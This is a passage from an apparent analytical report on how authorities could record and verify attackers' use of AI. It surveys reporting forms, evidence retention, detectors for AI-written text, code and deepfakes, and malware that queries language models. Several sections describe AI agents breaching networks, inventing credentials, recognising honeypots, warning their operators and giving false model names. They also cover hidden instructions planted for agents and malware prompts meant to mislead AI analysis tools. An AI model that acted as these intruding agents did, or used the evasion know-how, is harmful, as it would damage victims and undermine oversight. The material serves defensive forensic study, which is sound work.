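| Cause | No separate question | Fixed categories, then a written account | DORA's written account |
| Attachments | Malware, logs and outside analysis, all optional | No equivalent question | An outside firm's findings |

DORA's written account of the root cause is the most promising of these places to report AI use. Every firm with a major incident has to write one, and it is part of the final report, so investigators have had about a month to examine the evidence. But the fixed categories above it sort malicious acts by kind, such as fraud or deliberate damage by an insider, and none covers the attacker's tools. A supervisor would have to read every account to find those that mention AI.

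The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. This common format contains 99 items, about half of them optional, on the reporter, the incident, its impact and its closure. It covers accidents as well as attacks. FIRE has no item for an attacker's use of AI, so reporters can mention it only in the written descriptions. Countries can choose whether to adopt FIRE, and those that do will share its definitions. Adding one AI item to FIRE would therefore give comparable answers from several countries, while countries that add their own items will probably word them differently.

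### What the MITRE catalogue leaves out

Technique fields miss some uses of AI, although they are standard and easier for a computer to sort than a text box. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues fit all 13,873 observations of malicious activity into version 18 of the MITRE catalogue. But that version had no number for orchestration (the chaining of techniques that set GTG-1002 apart), for an agent's decisions about where to go next during an intrusion, or for steps an agent carried out with no human involved.

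The catalogue describes actions, so T1021, the use of remote services to reach another machine, applies whether a person or an agent typed the command. A list of such entries does not show who made the decisions or how quickly one step followed another. Counting the entries does not help much either, because in Anthropic's data the number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with the attacker's risk score (r = 0.27).

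CISA reached a similar conclusion from the victims' side in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks, such as ARTEX and HexStrike, use language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. According to the alert, they increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques or the flaws that attackers target. CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, but it gives no figure, and its new form would not supply one.

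MITRE has since added entries on AI. The catalogue has included obtaining AI tools, as T1588.007, since 2024. Version 19, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April, added the techniques "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. Attackers can do both on their own computers, where a victim is unlikely to see them. Version 20 followed on 13 October with what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE's summary does not mention orchestration or autonomous decisions, the two things Anthropic found missing.

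Changes to the catalogue also make it harder to compare reports over time. Version 19 split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Defense Evasion was the largest category in Anthropic's data, present in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts, and CISA's draft form still lists it. A report that uses the catalogue therefore has to state the version, or a change of label could look like a change in attackers' behaviour.

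A catalogue entry for orchestration would still be useful, because every form that uses the catalogue could adopt it without two years of consultation. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. But reporters tick the techniques they observed, and they rarely observe who or what was choosing the next step. A tick also can't show how certain the reporter is. A victim who suspects an agent would have to either overstate the case or leave the box empty, so even with a better catalogue, forms would need a separate question that allows for doubt.

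MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as covering attack paths that older security models miss. CISA's draft does not offer ATLAS. Adding it would help a company whose model an intruder had poisoned or stolen, but it would not show whether the intruder used AI.

### Reports that already mark AI

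American banks must report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more, to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In November 2024, FinCEN asked financial firms to add the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" to a report when they suspect that a fraudster used deepfake media, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The term goes both in a short note to FinCEN and in the main account of what happened. FinCEN also listed warning signs, such as a customer using a third-party webcam plug-in during a live identity check.

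FinCEN could introduce the deepfake term easily because it did not have to change the form. A bank can include the term on suspicion alone, as with the rest of the report, and analysts can find every report that contains it with one search. But analysts can infer very little from a missing term, because the bank may have ruled out a deepfake, failed to notice one, or never heard of the term. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can learn how many include the term only if FinCEN publishes a figure. The term also covers only fake media, so a bank would have no reason to use it if an AI agent broke into its network.

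The FBI takes complaints from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 it counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, out of roughly a million complaints and almost $21 billion in losses. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, or around $40,000 per AI complaint against $21,000 overall. AI may make fraud more profitable, but people who lose more may also look harder for an explanation and so be more likely to report AI. Complainants do not have to prove that AI was involved. They may fail to recognise a good voice clone or mistake a skilled human impersonator for AI, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

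The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks using AI agents, Switzerland's first. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Five is best read as a minimum, since it leaves out attacks in which nobody could confirm that an agent was involved. The figures also don't show how often agents succeed, because victims rarely have to report failed attacks and have less reason to investigate them closely.

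A FinCEN marker records a bank's suspicion, an FBI complaint records a member of the public's belief, and the Swiss figure records confirmed cases, so the three can't meaningfully be added together or compared as rates. An authority that publishes a count of AI-enabled attacks has to state what standard of proof it used.

### Proving that a report was timely and true

An authority that questions a report usually begins with dates, which can determine whether the report was late. In one GDPR case, a bug had exposed some Twitter users' private posts, and by 3 January 2019 staff at the American parent company had recognised it as a possible data breach. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data, learned of it on 7 January and notified the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator decided the Irish company should have known by 3 January at the latest, and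 in December 2020 fined it €450,000 for notifying late and failing to document the breach properly.

A company therefore needs a record of when the first alert came in, who assessed it, when each responsible part of the business found out and how the company judged the severity. Under HIPAA, a hospital that decides not to notify patients has to show that the breach probably did not compromise their data. Its assessment must consider the kind of data, who received it, whether anyone actually viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. DORA requires financial firms to record all their technology incidents, including those below the "major" threshold, so a regulator can check whether a firm classified them correctly.

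Some rules require a named person to vouch for the records. New York's financial regulator requires a company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign an annual statement saying whether the company complied with the rules. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even in a voluntary report. The offence does not cover honest mistakes, and CISA's draft form asks only for answers "to the best of your knowledge". A reporter who has not investigated AI involvement is safer answering "unknown" than "no".

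Penalties for failing to report vary. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and NIS2 sets the same ceiling for the most important organisations. In India, company officers can face up to a year in prison. CIRCIA sets no fine for a missed report, but it lets CISA demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

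Regulators also punish reports that are on time but misleading. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges that it had told investors its cyber risks were hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Although the case did not concern AI, a company that called an attack "highly sophisticated, AI-driven" without evidence would be taking a similar risk. Companies have a motive to do so, because weak defences look less blameworthy when an attack sounds unstoppable. An authority that asks whether an attack was AI-enabled should therefore also ask for the basis of a "yes".

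Lawsuits discourage companies from recording the details of an attack. Victims often hire forensic investigators through their lawyers in the hope of keeping the findings private, but in 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. Since then, companies have had good reason to keep written findings short, and it is easy to leave out an observation about AI that no law requires. CIRCIA bars litigants from using the reports it requires as evidence, and organisations that report to CISA voluntarily can apply to have the information shielded from public disclosure, but neither protection stops a court from ordering a company to hand over the underlying forensic evidence.

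### Which records would also show AI use

Most compliance evidence concerns the victim's conduct. A signed statement or a memo on severity can prove that a company acted properly, but it contains almost nothing about the attacker. Only the raw records could show AI involvement, and the rules on keeping them differ widely.

| Rule | What the organisation must keep | For how long | Value for establishing AI use |
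|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Relevant logs, memory captures, disk images, messages with the attacker, forensic reports | 2 years after the last report | High |
| New York finance | Audit trails for detecting and responding to serious incidents | 3 years | High, if they include individual commands |
| New York finance | Records supporting the annual statement | 5 years | Low |
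| HIPAA | Risk assessment and proof of notification | 6 years | Low |
| India | Logs of all computer systems | 180 days | High, but only briefly |
| China (Cybersecurity Law) | Network logs | At least 6 months | High, but only briefly |
| GDPR | The facts, effects and remedies of every breach | No fixed period | Depends on how much detail the organisation records |
| US suspicious-activity reports | The report and its supporting documents | 5 years | High for fake media, if the bank saved the original files |

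The longest retention periods tend to apply to the least useful records. A hospital must keep its written assessment of a breach for six years, but that rule does not require it to keep the network logs the assessment relied on. Six months is often too short for logs. Suppose an AI agent breaks into an Indian company on 1 March, and a model provider investigating the attacker's account warns the company on 1 October, 214 days later. If the company kept its logs for only the required 180 days, it would no longer have those from the first month of the intrusion, including the moment of entry.

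The CIRCIA proposal is the most useful of these rules for establishing AI use because it covers the contents of a computer's memory, which are lost when the machine is switched off. That memory may contain the instructions a malicious program sends to a model. But the proposal covers only records that an organisation already has. A victim that never logged individual commands would have no record of them to preserve, and one that wiped its machines to resume work before realising the incident was reportable would already have destroyed the evidence. In its alert, CISA advises organisations to send logs to a separate system that intruders cannot tamper with, and to practise capturing memory and disk images quickly. CISA offers this advice for defence, but the same preparation would help a company answer a question about AI use.

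An authority checking a report of phone fraud may need only the time of the call and the amount transferred. But to judge whether AI generated a voice or video, an examiner needs the recording, preferably the original file, because a compressed copy may lack telling details. Few of the reporting rules require companies to record calls.

Companies routinely record how they learned of an incident to prove when they became aware of it, and that record alone could show whether AI was used. If a model provider told them, the notice may identify the model and the account involved. CISA's draft form lists 25 ways in which a victim might have detected the traces it reports, including antivirus software, law enforcement and "unrelated 3rd party". The list has no entry for a model provider, so the victim would have to choose "unrelated 3rd party" or "other", and CISA could not distinguish these cases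 from the rest.

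## Signals in malware, messages and fake media

An organisation that has kept the attacker's files, messages and recordings can examine them for forensic signals, which are traces that bear on whether the attacker used AI. Most of these signals are side effects of how models write, but people produce them too. A few are components that malware needs to connect to a model, and these are much harder to attribute to anything other than AI. The table lists the signals roughly from weakest to strongest.

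| Signal | Why AI leaves it | How investigators check it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent language in a message | Models write fluently in most major languages | No reliable check | Fluent writers, translation software, copied emails |
| Tutorial-like comments, emoji and tidy reports in code | Models write for a reader who wants explanations | Reading the code; detection software | Tutorials, beginners, honest programmers' AI-written tools |
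| Unnatural sound or picture in a recording | Voice and video generators leave small errors | Detection software; a forensic examiner | Compression, bad phone lines, ordinary editing |
| Stray formatting marks and unedited placeholders | The attacker pasted a chatbot's answer without checking it | Reading the code | Text copied from web pages or manuals |
| Libraries or facts that do not exist | Models sometimes invent plausible names | Looking the name up | Typing errors; private or deleted libraries |
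| Chatbot refusals, or marks specific to one AI product | The attacker pasted the product's output | Comparing the mark with the product's known output | Reused files; a planted mark |
| An embedded prompt, access key and provider's address | The program cannot reach the model without them | Extracting them; running the program in isolation; network logs | Research prototypes and security tests |

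### Phishing messages

For years, security training taught staff to recognise phishing by its bad grammar. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that attackers now use AI models to match the tone of a target organisation or the local language, and to keep up a believable conversation before sending anything harmful. Grammar is therefore less useful for spotting phishing, but a well-written message is not evidence of AI, because criminals could always hire a fluent writer or copy a genuine email, and most legitimate messages are well written too.

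*A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, from the security company ReliaQuest, argues that a message that sounds too polished is now often the more suspicious one. It lists words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "seamless", but adds that no single word is suspicious on its own. Such a list may help an analyst sort messages that are already suspect, but it cannot support a "yes" to AI use on an incident report, because a great deal of ordinary corporate writing would match it.

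Software meant to recognise AI-written text has a poor record. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reviews tests from 2023, in which one study of 14 tools found them "neither accurate nor reliable" and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange put a detector's error rate at 32%. Models and detectors have both changed since, so those figures are no guide to today's rates. But *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that studies consistently find these tools fragile, since a detector trained on one family of models may still fail on text from another. Someone investigating a phishing email does not know which model, if any, wrote it.

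The best evidence that an attacker used AI to write a message is usually chatbot text the attacker forgot to delete. Readers have caught AI-written passages in scientific papers because they still contained "As an AI language model" or the label of a chatbot's button. ReliaQuest describes lures and scripts that still contain a refusal, an apology or a cheerful line introducing the requested code. It also gives weight to patterns across a campaign, such as dozens of near-identical files within a short time. Ordinary automation can also produce these patterns. They are more useful to an authority that can compare reports, because a single victim sees only its own copy.

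### Cloned voices and faked video

If a payments clerk transfers money after a call from someone who sounds like the finance director, investigators can quickly find out whether the caller was an impostor by asking the director. Establishing that AI generated the voice is much harder, because a good mimic or a criminal playing edited clips of the director's real speech could have made the same call.

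The clerk's impression of whether a voice was cloned does not help much. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Detection tools do well on the collections of fakes that researchers build for testing, but much worse on fakes from the outside world. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the detectors' ability to rank fakes above genuine material fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial tools did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since 2024, and detectors may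 have too, so judging a tool's current accuracy on phone calls or video meetings requires a recent test on that kind of recording.

A fake can also contain much genuine material. In the propaganda campaign with the cloned journalists' voices, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the makers appeared to have combined authentic video with montages and fabricated audio. An examiner has to test the sound and the picture separately, and in sections, because a single fakery score for the whole file may be low even when the crucial ten seconds are fake.

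### Style in code

Coding assistants tend to write code as if for a learner. They explain each step in a comment, number the stages and add encouraging messages that print in several colours. These features remain if an attacker copies the code into a file without editing it.

The security company Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories for these habits. It wrote a set of rules, each describing a text pattern, and found 22,331 distinct files that matched at least one rule between February 2025 and February 2026. Two rules for emoji in code accounted for 39% of the matches. Another 18% were packaged Python programs with features the company associates with language models, and 5% were scripts with more comments than code.

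Analysts then read 92 of the scripts by hand. More than half had names beginning "deepseek_", after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Some samples contained the numbered citation marks that DeepSeek's chatbot inserts when it searches the web. Others tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. No such library exists, so those files failed immediately. ReliaQuest considers invented libraries one of the stronger single signs of AI, although a human beginner could make the same mistake.

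The 22,331 files matched Arctic Wolf's rules, but they have not all been shown to be AI-written. Arctic Wolf gives no false-positive rate. Running the same rules on malware collected before 2022 would show how often they match code that was almost certainly written without a chatbot. The analysts also chose the 92 scripts for variety and unusual features, so the share named after DeepSeek cannot be applied to the rest. Even a name is weak evidence of AI use, because criminals use AI brands as bait. Some of the samples in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) did this, and only 12 of the 405 samples in that report were found on customers' machines. Signature-based antivirus software missed 39% of Arctic Wolf's files, but without a comparison to new human-written malware, this does not show that AI made them harder to catch.

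A single well-preserved script can be more convincing evidence of AI use than thousands of matches. On 3 June 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a company's Windows server and within minutes ran a script called Untitled1.ps1. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how the security company Huntress rebuilt the script from Windows' log of the commands that had been run. If that logging had been off and the attacker had deleted the file, Huntress would have had no code to examine for stylistic signs of AI.

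The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". AD is Active Directory, which manages accounts and computers on a Windows network. Huntress thinks the title came from a long exchange in which the attacker kept pasting errors back into a chatbot. The script tried five methods in turn to find the network's main server, and the last still contained a placeholder server name. After collecting lists of users, computers and groups, it produced a formatted web page summarising how well the theft had gone, which the attacker had no obvious need for. Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". Programmers also leave placeholders in code and give files silly titles, so any one of these features could come from a person, but a person seems unlikely to produce all of them in one short script.

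Google reached a similar judgement in May 2026 about a Python program that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. The program contained many textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently invented for the flaw. Google had high confidence that the attackers used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe they had used Gemini. Style can therefore support a finding that AI was involved even when it does not identify the model.

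### How well detectors recognise AI-written code

Researchers have trained software to make the same judgement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector and tested it on code from recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, it found 48% of the files in which AI had written any part, averaged over six ways of using AI. Among files that mixed human and AI code, it found only about 11% of those in which AI had written less than a fifth of the lines. Six statistical methods that needed no training on such code each found less than 1%, no better than chance.

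The detector did no worse on code from four models that were absent from its training, but it depended heavily on comments. One version found 47% of AI-involved files with the comments in place, 21% without them and 6% when it could use only the code itself. That is a serious limit for malware, which often reaches the victim as a compiled program with no comments.

False alarm rates also vary. Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, and it flagged fewer than 1% of them as AI-written. But the rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate, and when the detector classified individual lines, it wrongly marked 17% of them as AI-written. Forensic claims that AI wrote particular lines therefore need much more caution than claims about a whole file.

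Detectors make larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million code samples from people and 77 models. The researchers trained detectors on three programming languages and tested them mostly on other languages and other kinds of software. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best trained detector scored 43.1, below the 45.7 for random guessing. Performance fell more with a new kind of software than with a new language. Some human-written files were mistaken for AI-generated code by every detector. When the researchers read these files, they found unusual code but nothing typical of AI. Human-written malware is often deliberately unusual, so it would probably cause the same false alarms.

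Orel and colleagues also tested whether the style of a piece of code reveals which family of models wrote it. The best detector scored 32.8 out of 100. It correctly identified 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 18% of those from Gemini, and it misclassified almost half the code from the StarCoder family as human-written, so an incident report should not name a model on the basis of style.

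Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) found in *Droid* that AI output made to resemble human work easily defeated most existing detectors, but that training detectors on a small number of such examples largely fixed this weakness. The training helps only with the kinds of imitation included in it.

A victim without specialist software might ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a suspicious file. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested this with eight models on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and seven AI solutions from older code generators. When asked directly, GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which generator had written the code. It did much worse when told to examine the program's wording and purpose first, and several other models gave nearly the same answer every time. Two dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample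 AI-written, so they would flag nearly every file in a case, whether or not AI wrote it. The test was small, but it shows why an investigator needs to try a tool on known human code before relying on its results.

### Honest programmers use the same assistants

The main objection to these style signals is that honest programmers use the same AI assistants. Style is evidence of how someone wrote a file, but it does not show who prompted the model or whether AI made any difference to the attack.

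An AI-written script on a hacked server doesn't prove that the attacker used AI. The script may belong to the company's own IT staff, which investigators can usually determine from the account that ran it and when it ran. Or the attacker may have downloaded it from a legitimate public project whose author used an AI assistant. Attackers often use public tools. In the Huntress case, the attacker copied data out with s5cmd, a legitimate file-transfer tool, so any signs of AI in its code would not have shown that the attacker used AI.

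Even when the attacker asked a model for the script, the model may have contributed little to the attack. The Huntress intruder already had working credentials and followed a routine that criminals have used for years. The attack is AI-enabled under the any-use test, but AI probably did not make a material difference. In a report, "AI probably wrote the script that mapped the network" is more accurate than "AI-enabled attack" and more useful to other victims.

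The objection is weaker when nobody could have downloaded the code. The flaw in Google's two-factor case was previously unknown, so the attackers probably did not copy the exploit from a public project, and the signs of AI in it probably reflect how they or their partners worked. In other cases the objection will get stronger as AI assistants write more ordinary software, because the same signs will become as common in harmless files as in malicious ones.

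Attackers can also remove these marks, and ReliaQuest expects the obvious ones to disappear as awareness spreads. A file without them is therefore weak evidence that no AI was involved. Attackers can plant marks too. North Korean groups have put Russian-language text in their programs to mislead investigators, according to *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro. The researchers gave an AI coding tool a published analysis of a spy group's malware and asked it to recreate the tools. The result resembled the original as far as the analysis had described it, though it still needed an expert to make it work. An investigator who matched such a copy to the original could blame the wrong group. Arctic Wolf adds that AI leaves the same marks in the work of state agencies and petty criminals, which removes some of the differences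 that analysts used to rely on.

### Malware that calls a model

Some traces identify a particular AI product. COINBAIT was a fake cryptocurrency site for stealing passwords. Google concluded that criminals had built it with the AI website builder Lovable, because it used Lovable's software components and loaded images from Lovable's servers. The site's code also contained long diagnostic messages that recorded each theft as it happened.

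Malware that calls a model while it runs has to contain or fetch the provider's internet address, the model's name and usually an access key, a password-like string that identifies the account to the provider. It also needs a prompt, the plain-language instruction that it sends to the model. An analyst can often read all of these in the file, then run the program on an isolated machine and watch it send the prompt and act on the reply. The malware would not work without these items, and a programmer's habits cannot explain them, so they are close to conclusive evidence that the attacker built AI into it.

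The first case that Google observed in a live operation came from Ukraine. On 10 July 2025, the country's national response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails impersonating ministry officials, sent from a compromised account, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attachment contained a program CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) explains that the program collected details of the computer, searched three folders for documents and sent what it found to the attackers. A language model generated the commands for this from written descriptions. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services.

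Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, accessed through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. The MITRE catalogue now records the same details, but CERT-UA's public summary does not name the model. One prompt contained instructions to write commands that would copy office and text documents into a single folder, and to return only the command. The malware ran the model's output without checking it.

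| Malware | Model it calls | Complication for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | The attackers probably used stolen access keys |
| PROMPTFLUX | "gemini-1.5-flash-latest" | The name refers to whichever release was current |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | The prompts look harmless on their own |
| PROMPTSPY | "gemini-2.5-flash-lite" | The attackers can replace the access key remotely |
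| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tool the victim has installed | The calls may come from the victim's own account |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss:20b | The model can run on the attacker's own hardware |

An access key identifies an account, but the account may not be the attacker's. If the keys in PROMPTSTEAL were stolen, the provider's records would first identify another victim. QUIETVAULT steals programmers' credentials and uses AI tools already on the infected machine to search for more secrets, so its requests could look like an employee's normal work.

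The model's name may not identify the exact version used. PROMPTFLUX, a program that Google judged to be still in testing in 2025, asked Gemini for new code to help it avoid antivirus software. Its setting always selected the newest stable release, so an investigator needs the date of each call, and perhaps Google's records, to tell which version it used. PROMPTFLUX also saved the replies in a file on the infected computer, so an investigator might be able to read them without Google's help.

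HONESTCUE leaves less evidence behind because it asks Gemini for the source code of its next stage, then compiles and runs the result in memory without saving it to disk. Google found that the prompts were not malicious in themselves. One asked for a program that prints a greeting, and another for a program that downloads and runs a file, which an honest developer might also want. A provider that saw only the prompts would have little reason for suspicion, but a victim's report of the malware would give it the missing context.

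Investigators can still misread such evidence. Connections to a model provider's address are normal in an office where staff use chatbots, so investigators have to trace the traffic to the malicious program. An embedded prompt does not always mean that the malware calls a model. FRUITSHELL, which attackers have used in real operations, contains prompts meant to mislead the AI tools that defenders use to analyse suspicious files. The program may also have come from a research laboratory rather than an attacker, as PromptLock did.

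Even when malware does call a model, the model may have contributed little to the attack. About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection matched its rule for programs that call a model, and much of that use was primitive, such as choosing names or composing messages. The code also shows only what the program was built to do, not whether the model replied. It would not have replied if the provider had already closed the account when the malware ran. Logs from the time of the attack can show that the program and the provider exchanged data, though the contents are normally encrypted.

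Malware like PromptLock is the hardest to identify as AI-enabled because its model can run on the attacker's own hardware. Its traffic may then look like ordinary communication between malware and its operator, so investigators would need to recover the program with the prompts still inside it.

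## Signals of an AI agent working inside a network

An AI agent can break into a network without leaving unusual files. It can run on the attacker's computer, log in with a stolen password and send the same commands a person would type. The victim then has only its own records of logins, commands, network connections and requests to cloud accounts as evidence. Agents tend to behave differently from people and from fixed scripts, but each difference also has causes that don't involve AI.

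| Behaviour in the logs | What else produces it | Counts against a script? | Counts against a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several requests a second | Scripts, vulnerability scanners | No | Yes |
| Many sessions at once from many addresses | Botnets, proxy services, teams | No | A little |
| Days of work without a break | Scheduled scripts, botnets, teams in shifts | No | A little |
| A new approach seconds after an unexpected error | Skilled intruders; scripts with built-in alternatives | Yes | Only if it is too fast to type |
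| Plausible but wrong names and credentials | Password-guessing lists; notes from another victim | A little | A little |
| Repeating steps that had already worked | Scripts that retry; badly coordinated teams | A little | A little |
| Plans or reasoning written into commands | People's own notes; copied scripts | Yes, if they refer to something just discovered | A little |
| Output trimmed and divided for a program to read | Careful scripts; commands pasted from a chatbot | A little | Yes, unless pasted |
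| A stolen credential tried in shortened form | A person copying from a screen that hides secrets | Yes | A little |

### Speed, adaptation and mistakes

Speed and continuous activity are easy to measure but do little to distinguish an agent from other software or a team of people. Nobody types several commands a second for long, but scanners have worked at that rate for decades. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, open many sessions at once, and a team in shifts can work through the night. An agent may also be active only during office hours if it has to wait for its operator's approval.

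Adaptation is better evidence than speed that an intruder is not a script. A script follows steps written before the attack, so an unexpected error usually makes it stop or move on to the next step. An agent reads the error and writes a new command. In the logs, this can appear as a command containing a password or folder name that the intruder could have learned only from the previous command's output. Scripts can do this where their developers foresaw the need, and competent human intruders do it constantly. Speed and adaptation are therefore most informative together. Most people could not write ten commands in a minute, each depending on the last, and most scripts could not adapt to the victim that closely.

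Language models also make up plausible details when they lack information. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A victim might see a login attempt for a username that fits the company's pattern but belongs to nobody, or a query for a database table that does not exist. Such errors can also come from password-guessing tools, which try likely usernames, usually from long lists, or from a human attacker working from notes on a different victim. Many systems log the username but not the password, so a login attempt with an invented password looks like any other failed login.

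The security company Elastic lists other oddities that responders noticed in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and took routes that no person would have chosen. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything. Human attackers can also produce some of them, since parallel scripts repeat each other's work and a beginner using an expert's tools may alternate between skilled moves and mistakes.

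Some agents write their plans into the commands they send, usually as comments, which the computer ignores. People write comments too, and a script that a chatbot wrote before the attack may be full of them. A comment is much stronger evidence of a live agent if it responds to something the intruder discovered a few seconds earlier.

### Honeypots that put a question to the intruder

Researchers study attackers with honeypots, decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to pick out AI agents by hiding instructions in a decoy server's login banner and in the output of its commands. In one, they asked any language model reading it to enter an invented command, "cat8193". A simple script would ignore the instruction, but a person could understand it, so the researchers also measured how quickly the answer came to tell agents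 from people.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or about one in a million. In Reworr and Volkov's own tests, agents based on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most of the bots attacking the decoys were equally fast, so timing was useful only after the question had ruled out scripts. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they suspected it was a person who had followed the instruction. They could not check who was behind any of the eight, so the error rate is unknown.

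The count covers attackers in 2024, and the method works less well on newer models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hidden instruction that asked agents running five recent models to state which model they were. None identified its model correctly in 30 attacks. Every agent recognised the trick, and many warned their operators that the server was a trap.

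### Decoys that make agents identify themselves

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they built the question into the service. One of their decoys offers valuable access keys but accepts a connection only from a client that names the model it uses. It also requires short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the keys. Agents comply because the request looks like a normal step towards getting the keys. The researchers compared the writing with samples from known models, since models differ in wording and in the details they include.

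The researchers tested 15 models with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands. The agents carried out seven kinds of task, from finding flaws to stealing data. The name an agent declared was enough to identify the right model in 84% to 90% of attacks, depending on the decoy. The agent's writing alone identified the model in 45% of attacks on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Using the writing when the agent gave no believable name raised accuracy to 90–92%, even when the researchers had left the attacker's harness or task out of the training data.

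A fourth decoy identified the harness without asking the agent any questions. It leaked three credentials, which some harnesses partly hide before the model sees them. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens certain keys to their first six and last four characters, and unless the model detects the change, it will try to log in with the shortened version. The decoy also left one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness would time out. Rules written before the test identified the correct harness in 92% of attacks. Three of the failures were sessions of four to six requests, too short to identify the harness clearly.

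The model names that agents give are unreliable even when the agents have not been told to lie. In 32% of attacks the agent gave at least one false name, most often that of a retired model. Agents running 13 of the 15 models identified themselves at some point as an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one agent running Grok-4.6 gave 41 different names in a single attack. When the researchers instructed agents to give a particular false name, they gave it in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of identifying models by name fell from 95% to 8%. Analysis of the agents' writing still identified the right model in 77% of attacks, but that test covered only six models and one task. A victim who finds a model's name in a log should record it as a lead.

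Every attacker in these experiments was an agent, so the figures measure how well the decoys tell agents apart, but not how often the decoys would mistake a person or a script for an agent, which is the error that matters most for an incident report. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI tool that recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed what to look for, and 19% of the time without the list.

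Studies of ordinary websites do include people. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026), seven AI browsing agents and human volunteers booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the people and from each other. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds conventional web crawlers to the comparison and also examines network traffic. Both studies help websites that suspect automated visitors, but an intruder working through a command line leaves no mouse movements. None of these studies had known people, scripts and agents break into the same network, so the error rate for telling them apart in that setting has not been measured.

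### An intrusion that Sysdig attributed to an agent

Investigators of a real intrusion have to judge from a single case. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion captured by Sysdig, a cloud-security company. On 10 May 2026 an intruder entered a server through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for running Python code in a web browser. The intruder stole two cloud credentials, used them to fetch a login key from Amazon's cloud, and opened eight sessions on a second server. It copied the contents of an internal database in under two minutes. Sysdig concluded that an AI agent had run the later stages, the first such intrusion it had captured.

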